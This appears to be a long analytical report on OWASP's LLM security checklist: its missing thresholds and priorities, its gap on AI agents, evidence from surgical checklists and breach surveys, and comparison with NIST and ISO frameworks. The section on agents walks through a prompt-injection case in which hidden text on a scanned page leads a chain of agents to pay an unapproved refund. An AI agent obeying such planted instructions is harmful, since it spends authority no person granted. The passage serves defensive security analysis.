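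For the incident exercise, the company could imagine that a customer posts a screenshot of an internal price list. The security team suspends the assistant, corrects the label and uses the log to find every other customer whose search returned the list. Legal counsel decides whom to notify. Deleting the document may not be enough, because vectors marked as deleted can stay in an index, readable to an attacker, until someone rebuilds it. The exercise would show whether anyone knows how to rebuild the index.

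### When is an item finished?

None of this detail comes from the items, which set no thresholds and don't describe what evidence would show that a task is complete. One company could tick "implement least privilege access controls" after a meeting and another after a month of testing. The company in the example would have to write its own tests, perhaps like these:

| Checklist item | A version the company could check |
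| --- | --- |
| Catalogue data sources and their sensitivity | Every document has an owner and a label; a random check of 200 finds no confidential document marked public |
| Implement least privilege | In 300 varied searches from a customer account, no internal or confidential passage reaches the model |
| Confirm that audit records are secure | The assistant's administrators can't edit the log; the security team can trace any recent answer within an hour |
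| Include an LLM incident in exercises | One exercise a year, with a named person to fix each problem found |

The test uses 300 searches because, if 1% of searches leaked, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent searches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, but only for searches like those in the test, and a determined attacker will try others.

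The checklist doesn't rank its items either, so a small team without time for all of them gets no advice on which to choose. Studying competitors comes first and appears to count as much as access control. Some tasks also appear more than once. Red teaming is in the inventory area, as a check on whether deployed systems require it; in the implementation area, as part of every production release; and in an area of its own.

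The checklist's disclaimer that it is not exhaustive partly excuses the lack of thresholds, since a hospital and a furniture shop shouldn't have the same limits and precise numbers would have aged badly. The disclaimer is less convincing on priorities and evidence, because a short document for beginners could have marked a few items as urgent and given an example of a finished one. It also doesn't excuse the RAG area, where the checklist recommends the technique as efficient and transparent without mentioning who may see the retrieved documents.

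### AI agents

The largest gap is AI agents, which are models that take actions through tools and accounts, often over many steps. The checklist deals mainly with LLM applications and "their function in creating generated content", which was a reasonable scope in early 2024. No item covers agents, their permissions or their identities, although OWASP had already included excessive agency, the danger of giving a model too much power to act, in its 2023 LLM Top 10.

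Darapaneni and colleagues show why this matters with an imagined government office that uses three agents to handle complaints. A citizen attaches a scanned page with instructions, invisible to people but readable by the model, to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The first agent summarises the page accurately. The second treats the summary as part of the case file and requests a refund, and the third has the power to pay it. Each agent does its job, but no human has decided to pay. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

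The checklist's least-privilege and trust-boundary items would help here if the team thought to apply them to agents, but they leave several decisions open, including which account an agent should use. If it works through an employee's account, the log may not show which of them acted. If it has a powerful account of its own, a customer might use the agent to reach records they couldn't open directly. The team also has to decide which actions need human approval, what the agent may remember between tasks, and when to check its permissions again, since it may lose them partway through a task.

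OWASP has since addressed many of these points in other documents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list of risks on 9 December 2025. The list starts with agent goal hijack, in which hidden text redirects what an agent is trying to do, followed by tool misuse, then identity and privilege abuse. It also covers poisoned memory, false messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. It links most of the ten risks to real incidents or demonstrated attacks, which makes it more concrete than the checklist's questions.

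The 2026 LLM Top 10, published in August, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 6,639 recorded incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' judgement for the rest. Prompt injection is still first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. This is plausible, but incident counts alone can't confirm it.

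OWASP attributes excessive agency to giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, so the main remedy is to reduce them. If the company in the example wants its assistant to read calendars, it should choose a tool that can't delete appointments. Wilson recommends read-only tools where possible, requests that stay within the user's permissions, a separate checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin points out that Wilson works for a security company, but none of these measures requires a particular product.

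Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the same edition. Output checks are still worth keeping, because they stopped the leak through the director's browser.

The newest guidance is also the most practical. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, is for people who build and defend agents. It covers identity and access controls, protection while an agent is running, supply chains and testing. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which, according to OWASP's *Resources Library*, requires agents to be inspectable and traceable. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports that security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in May 2026. They recommended that organisations treat each agent as a distinct user with its own minimal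 permissions, and start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The company in the example would therefore start an agent on the 2,000 public documents.

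## Who uses it, and does it work?

Many people have written about the checklist, but that doesn't show that any organisation has carried it out. A company could also complete every item without preventing any incidents.

### Who cites it?

The clearest citations come from OWASP itself. *General controls*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, lists the checklist as a reference for organisations setting up an AI programme, meaning the policies, responsibilities and inventory they use to govern AI. OWASP's *Secure AI Adoption and Governance* describes a newer initiative that builds on the checklist. OWASP evidently still finds the checklist useful, but neither citation is an independent endorsement.

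Infosecurity Magazine reported the checklist's release, ITSPmagazine interviewed Dunn, and Resilient Cyber summarised its contents. In a blog post from the software-security company ReversingLabs, security specialist Chris Romeo calls the checklist's question format "tricky to understand" and says that blunt questions are too easy to skip. One of the threat-modelling questions, for example, is how attackers will "accelerate exploit attacks" against the organisation and its people. Romeo would instead describe an attacker who uses AI to personalise a phishing message so that an employee is more likely to click the link. He has a point, because a team can work out who would receive such a message and what would stop it.

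In their academic review *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, Ferrag, Alwahedi and colleagues (2024) recommend the defences in "the OWASP LLM security checklist", including red teaming and continuous monitoring. This is weak support for the checklist, because the recommendation takes up one paragraph of a very long review and they didn't test the advice. They may also have meant OWASP's LLM Top 10, since they don't give the checklist's full title and their footnote leads to the Top 10 project.

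It is less clear whether any government or regulator recommends the checklist. A company that needs official backing should check its own regulator's guidance rather than rely on OWASP's reputation.

### Who uses it?

Named users of the checklist are much harder to find than citations. There is no well-known case of a company, university or public body that has described adopting or adapting it. Download counts wouldn't show whether organizations use it, because people download many documents they never read. Templates from security vendors wouldn't either, because they only show that a vendor expects some demand.

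There are no known case studies, but organisations may be using the checklist without saying so publicly. Most keep their security plans private, and a half-finished checklist would show attackers which protections may be missing. A CISO may also have copied items into an internal policy without crediting OWASP. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the checklist has a few dozen serious users or many thousands. A useful case study would name the organisation, the items it completed and what it changed as a result.

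None of the works above measures whether the checklist reduces harm. A good test would compare the number of incidents over several years at similar organisations with and without the checklist. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications.

### Do checklists reduce oversights?

Dunn justifies the format by claiming that checklists reduce oversights. The most famous support is a study of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). It followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

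The surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Besides introducing the checklist, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each hospital where its care was weak, and staff got lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

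It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the surgical checklist, because Haynes and colleagues didn't assign it at random and something else could have changed between the two periods. They also consider the Hawthorne effect, where people work better because they know they are being studied. Having an observer in the operating room didn't explain the results, but the teams still knew about the project.

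A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), was less encouraging. The province planned to publish how often each hospital used a surgical checklist, and hospitals adopted one between 2008 and 2010. The study compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
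| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist could quite possibly have had a modest benefit there. But an effect as large as in the 2009 study, where deaths nearly halved, is far outside that range.

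Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, since about 61% of the procedures didn't involve a hospital stay. That can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among patients who stayed in hospital or had emergency surgery.

Another possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) covered Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape's editorial about the study. Most of the hospitals ran training or another programme to introduce the checklist, but the province didn't require formal team training.

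Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete, but Urbach and colleagues warn that selection bias probably explains much of the difference. For example, staff may be most likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

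### How similar is the OWASP checklist?

The OWASP checklist is mostly a list of projects, some of which its readers have never attempted. By contrast, a surgical checklist mostly reminds experts of things they already know how to do, such as counting sponges, a task that is clearly either finished or unfinished.

| | Surgical checklist | OWASP checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 19 | 79 |
| When people use it | At three fixed points in every operation | Whenever the organisation chooses |
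| Who confirms an item | The team, aloud | Whoever the organisation appoints |
| Typical item | The needle and sponge counts are complete | Establish an AI policy |
| Can the team check it on the spot? | Usually | Rarely |

In surgery, the checklist also makes the team pause at the last moment when they can still fix a mistake. The OWASP checklist doesn't create such a pause, so if a company forgets to look into insurance, nobody will be waiting for an answer.

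The surgical evidence therefore only slightly supports Dunn's claim. A list of topics can stop a manager from overlooking one, and it might prompt a lawyer to consider indemnities for the first time. But they still have to write a good policy, and the studies don't show whether a list helps with that.

A company could make parts of the checklist more like the surgical one. Before each new version of its document assistant goes live, the developer, the security lead and the assistant's owner could meet for five minutes and confirm aloud that:

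- a search from a customer account returned no internal documents;
- the log records which documents the assistant retrieved;
- the assistant has no permissions that it didn't have last time, or someone has approved the new ones;
- everyone knows who can switch the assistant off tonight.

These are short and easy to check, and there is still time to delay the release. The Harvard School of Public Health published similar advice with the 2009 results, saying that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". The OWASP checklist is not short, and there is no sign that anyone tested it this way, although Dunn revised it after comments from practitioners.

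Research on AI checklists also suggests that the people who will use them should help design them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to develop a fairness checklist, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They warn that checklists "may be misused" unless they reflect what practitioners need. ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist* reports that people have misused or ignored checklists in aviation, medicine and structural engineering too.

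Madaio, Chen and colleagues later looked at how practitioners might adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. They note that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail that people need to use them. The OWASP checklist has the same problem. Both projects studied how to design and adapt a checklist, not whether using one makes AI systems fairer.

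### What can breach surveys show?

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report has some of the most detailed figures on whether companies do what the checklist recommends. For the latest edition (IBM, 2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research and analysed the results. *Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

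| Reported by breached organisations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finished AI policy | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Red teaming or similar testing | 22% | 25% |
| A security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

In the 2026 report, 35% of the organisations had no policy and another 33% were still working on one. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), only 19% coordinated the work of their governance and security teams. This is discouraging, because the checklist requires lawyers, managers and engineers to work together.

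The changes between the two years are less certain than they look in the table, because Ponemon studies a different group of organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random. The 34% for audits in IBM (2025) is also a share of organisations that already had an AI policy, so the figures for individual practices may not describe all breached organisations. The rise in shadow AI incidents is large enough to take seriously, but some of it could come from companies getting better at noticing them.

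IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. But only 40% of organisations in the whole sample used such controls on AI models and data.

IBM's survey can't show whether policies and controls prevent breaches, because every organisation in it had a breach. Suppose that 680 of 1,000 companies have no AI policy and 320 have one, and attackers breach a tenth of each group. That gives 68 breached companies without a policy and 32 with one. A survey of those 100 companies would find that 68% had no policy, as IBM's did, even though the policy made no difference.

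Including companies that had no breach would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show that AI policies reduce breaches. A company that can afford to write an AI policy can probably also afford more security staff, who may be the reason it has fewer breaches. Timing matters too, since some companies write a policy only after something goes wrong.

IBM's cost figures have the same weakness. Identity and access management was associated with breaches that cost $225,622 less, about 4.5% of the $4.99 million average. This fits the checklist's advice on least privilege. But as ComplexDiscovery explains, the survey examines each factor separately, and organisations with good access management are likely to do other things well.

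The document assistant example showed that the case for access controls doesn't depend on the survey. A policy is harder to justify without the survey, because it only helps if people follow it.

### What has OWASP built on it?

OWASP has since published several resources that fill gaps in the checklist. The first, in 2024, was a guide to setting up an AI Security Center of Excellence, a group drawn from several departments that runs an organisation's AI security programme. The checklist tells a company to assign responsibilities, while the guide covers who should lead the work and how the departments should cooperate. The guide would be most useful to a large company whose AI work is spread over many departments.

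Dunn went on to lead Threat Defense COMPASS, which helps security teams decide which threats to deal with first. OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0* is a spreadsheet that combines threats, weaknesses and defences in one dashboard. Teams can use it to assess threats from attackers who have AI tools, as well as threats to products the company already uses, such as Microsoft Copilot, and to projects it is still considering. The instructions are in OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook*, dated 10 September 2025.

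COMPASS addresses one of the checklist's main weaknesses, its lack of priorities. Its threat ranking still depends on what the team enters, so a company that doesn't know about an AI tool can't rank the threats to it. The AI Exchange has simpler advice for a company that is just starting, which is to list current AI uses and ideas, then work out the threats, the controls and who is responsible for them.

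OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is the newest addition and is for companies that already follow other rules. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS. A security team worried about prompt injection can look up which controls in its existing framework address it, and may find that some are already in place. The crosswalk starts from vulnerabilities, so it is little help with checklist items on insurance or business cases.

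### When does an organisation need NIST or ISO instead?

Two of the best-known alternatives are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand each system and who it could affect), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). An organisation repeats these as its systems change.

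ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work and keep improving it. Accredited auditors can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The AI Exchange compares ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, and describes ISO/IEC 42001 as fully covering what an AI programme needs. But the standard doesn't explain how to train models, trace data or keep testing a system, so engineers need other guidance for those tasks.

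| | OWASP checklist | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it provides | Topics for a first review | A repeatable process for managing risk | Requirements for a management system |
| Independent certificate | No | No | Yes |
| Best suited to | A company choosing its first AI tools | An organisation with many systems to compare and monitor | A supplier whose customers want proof |

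A small firm that wants to give 30 employees a chatbot could start with the checklist and probably needs neither the NIST framework nor the ISO certificate. A bank with 50 AI systems needs a consistent way to decide which are the riskiest, and the NIST framework suits that better than completing the checklist for each system. A company that sells AI software to hospitals may need the ISO certificate, because buyers can't verify that it has completed the OWASP checklist. Buyers should still ask for security test results, since the certificate covers how the company manages its AI and doesn't show that a particular product can resist an attack.
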